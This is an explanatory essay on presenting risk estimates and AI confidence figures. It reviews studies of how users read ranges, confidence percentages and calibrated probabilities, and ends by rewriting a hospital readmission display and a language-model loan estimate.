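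More caution isn't always better. A minister who postpones a rescue to gather more information may lose the chance to carry it out. Survey experiments also measure what professionals say they would do, without all the pressures of a real decision. Still, numbers seem to prompt decision-makers to ask for more information, so it makes sense to tell them what they could get, in a one-line note such as "a blood test could move this estimate below 8%."

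### A range or a single value

There is only weak evidence that users trust a range more than a single number, even though a range seems more honest. Witteman and colleagues cite interviews in which people seemed to find ranges of cancer risk more credible than single values, but a later experiment found no overall difference in credibility. In that experiment, a range given in text made the risk feel larger.

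A range is useful mainly because it lets users see whether the estimate is precise enough to decide on. If a clinic's threshold for treatment is 8%, a display with only "12%" would hide a range that extends below 8%. When the range includes the threshold, the display should have a written note about this, because a busy reader may not notice.

The text also has to explain what the range covers. "9% to 16%" could mean that risk varies within the group, from 9% for the healthiest patients to 16% for the sickest. It could also mean that the group's average risk is uncertain, which is what an interval calculated from past cases describes. A sentence such as "the true rate for patients like this one is probably between 9% and 16%" rules out the first reading.

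Putting the single value before the range gives people one number to remember. This order is a matter of judgment, since none of these studies compared it with the reverse. If there is no defensible way to calculate a range, a plain statement such as "nobody has tested this estimate on patients over 80" is better than an invented range.

### What "85% confident" means to users

Many AI products show a confidence figure beside an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about such figures and heard at least four interpretations:

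- The answer has an 85% chance of being correct.
- 85% of the answer is correct.
- The answer agrees with its source, or relies on it, to that extent.
- The system has already checked the answer.

One participant said that if a system was very confident, she would know it had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during their interviews. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but taking high confidence to mean the system has double-checked is dangerous because it encourages people to skip their own checks.

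Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one question, which was about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a label, a sentence or a percentage that indicated high or low confidence. The percentage was either 85% or 30%.

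These signs had surprisingly little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, they also trusted percentages slightly less than the labels "high" and "low", although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

Learning whether the answer was correct affected trust much more. On average, trust rose 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell 1.42 points if it was wrong. Trust also fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. Each participant saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to use a confidence figure over time.

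### Whether calibrated confidence changes decisions

If people hardly react to the difference between 85% and 30%, correcting an estimate from 85% to 75% may have no visible effect on them. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. In one task, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay.

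Some participants saw a neural network's original probabilities, and others saw probabilities corrected by isotonic regression. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But participants trusted both versions about equally, and their decisions followed the corrected probabilities no more closely than the original ones.

Calibration may still be useful. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the displayed probabilities and people's decisions. That correlation depends heavily on whether people give higher ratings when they see higher numbers. Isotonic regression leaves the order of the cases nearly unchanged, so the correlation might stay the same even if the correction led people to cancel on more of the right days. The study doesn't report whether people's decisions turned out better.

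Nizri and colleagues also tried distorting the calibrated probabilities. According to prospect theory, which describes how people make decisions under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The researchers therefore shifted the displayed numbers the other way, using a formula that turns 10% into about 5% and 80% into about 94%. People's decisions then followed the calibrated predictions more closely in both tasks, while their stated trust stayed about the same.

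This is a bad idea for a risk display, even though it worked in the experiment. A patient with a 10% risk would see "5%", and anyone who compared the displayed numbers with outcomes would find them badly calibrated. The formula is also approximate, and it turns 95% into slightly more than 100%. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by other researchers in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI system displayed more confidence than it should have. But an exaggeration that helps when the system is usually right will do harm when it is wrong, and the user can't tell when that is.

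Calibrated confidence also doesn't prevent people from relying on a system too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of cases. After making a first choice, they saw a simulated AI assistant's diagnosis with a confidence figure that was calibrated by design. If the assistant was wrong and disagreed with their first choice, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

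The researchers didn't assign levels of trust at random, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between doctors or cases. But in experiments, they reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% by showing reasons against the assistant's answer when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low.

### Whether users notice a poor adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users work out for themselves how far to trust a system. Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, then got advice on five of them from a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

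The third experiment had 420 participants. The model advising them was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant had been very sure of. Some participants had a conversation with the model, and others saw only a one-line hint giving its recommended answer. Half of each group learned the correct answer after every question. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

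| Type of advice | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad adviser. Those who did not see them followed it about as often as the good one (38% versus 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). This happened even though the instructions for the conversations had warned that the adviser might not always be correct, so a general disclaimer at the bottom of a screen probably won't achieve much.

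An earlier experiment in the same study suggests that noticing errors isn't enough either. Participants didn't see the correct answers but still rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one. Yet on the last question, they followed the bad adviser 89% of the time and the good one 90%.

These advisers were trying to persuade people and showed no confidence figures, so the percentages don't apply to an ordinary risk calculator, but its users also lack feedback. A patient who sees a ten-year risk won't know for ten years whether the event happens, and even then a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether the calculator is accurate. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

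The supplier therefore has to provide the track record that users can't build up for themselves. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a model's stated and observed accuracy influenced people's trust more than the confidence shown with each prediction. So a line showing how the model's estimates compared with actual outcomes at the last check should be more useful than "AI confidence: 85%". None of these experiments tested such a line, so a hospital that adds one should watch whether its staff use it.

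If a product must show confidence in an answer, it should explain what the figure means, for example "of the answers we mark 85%, about 85 in 100 have been correct". It can add "nobody has checked this answer" to prevent the most dangerous misreading, which is that someone has. When the figure is a risk, the product should avoid the word "confidence".

### Rewriting a bad display

Suppose a hospital's software shows this when a patient with heart failure goes home:

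> Risk: 12.3704%

The hospital asks the supplier what the number refers to and looks up its own records. The event is an unplanned return to hospital within 12 months. The estimate draws on 400 similar past patients, of whom 49 returned, which gives a 95% interval of 9% to 16%. In January 2026, the hospital also checked the software on 500 new patients whose stated risks had been between 10% and 14%, and 65 of them had returned. A better display would be:

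> **This patient has about a 12% chance of an unplanned return to hospital within 12 months of going home.** About 12 of 100 patients like this one return, and 88 do not. The true rate for such patients is probably between 9% and 16%. Readmission model version 3.2 produced this estimate, which is based on 400 similar past patients and assumes usual care. At the last check, in January 2026, 13% of 500 new patients with estimates of 10% to 14% had returned.

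The first line gives the event, the period and a rounded value, which is all a hurried reader needs. The second repeats the risk as a frequency and mentions the patients who don't return, so that readers don't picture only the bad outcomes. A separate sentence gives the range and explains what it covers.

The result of the last check appears as 13% rather than "65 of 500" because the larger numbers could make the risk feel greater. The date of the check lets a reader notice if nobody has tested the software for three years, and the version number shows whether the check applies to the software now in use. The hospital had to wait a full year for patients' outcomes, so the most recent patients it could include were those who went home in 2024.

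The display leaves out a verbal label because whether a risk is "low" or "high" depends on what the reader plans to do. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone above 8%, the display can add "above the hospital's 8% threshold for home visits".

Some readers will find five statements too many. A patient's version can keep the first three and put the rest under a heading that expands on the same page. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer this arrangement to pop-up windows, and they admitted they didn't always take the time to check sources. Staff who use the number to make decisions should see the range and the last check without clicking.

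The format is most useful when something is missing. For the bank that asked a language model about an applicant in five different wordings, an honest display would read:

> **This applicant has roughly a 10% to 20% chance of defaulting within 12 months.** A language model produced this estimate. Its average answers ranged from 10% to 22%, depending on how we worded the question. We did not use similar past cases, and we have not yet compared the model's estimates with outcomes.

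A loan officer who reads this knows that the number is little more than a guess, which "Risk: 15.0%" would have hidden.
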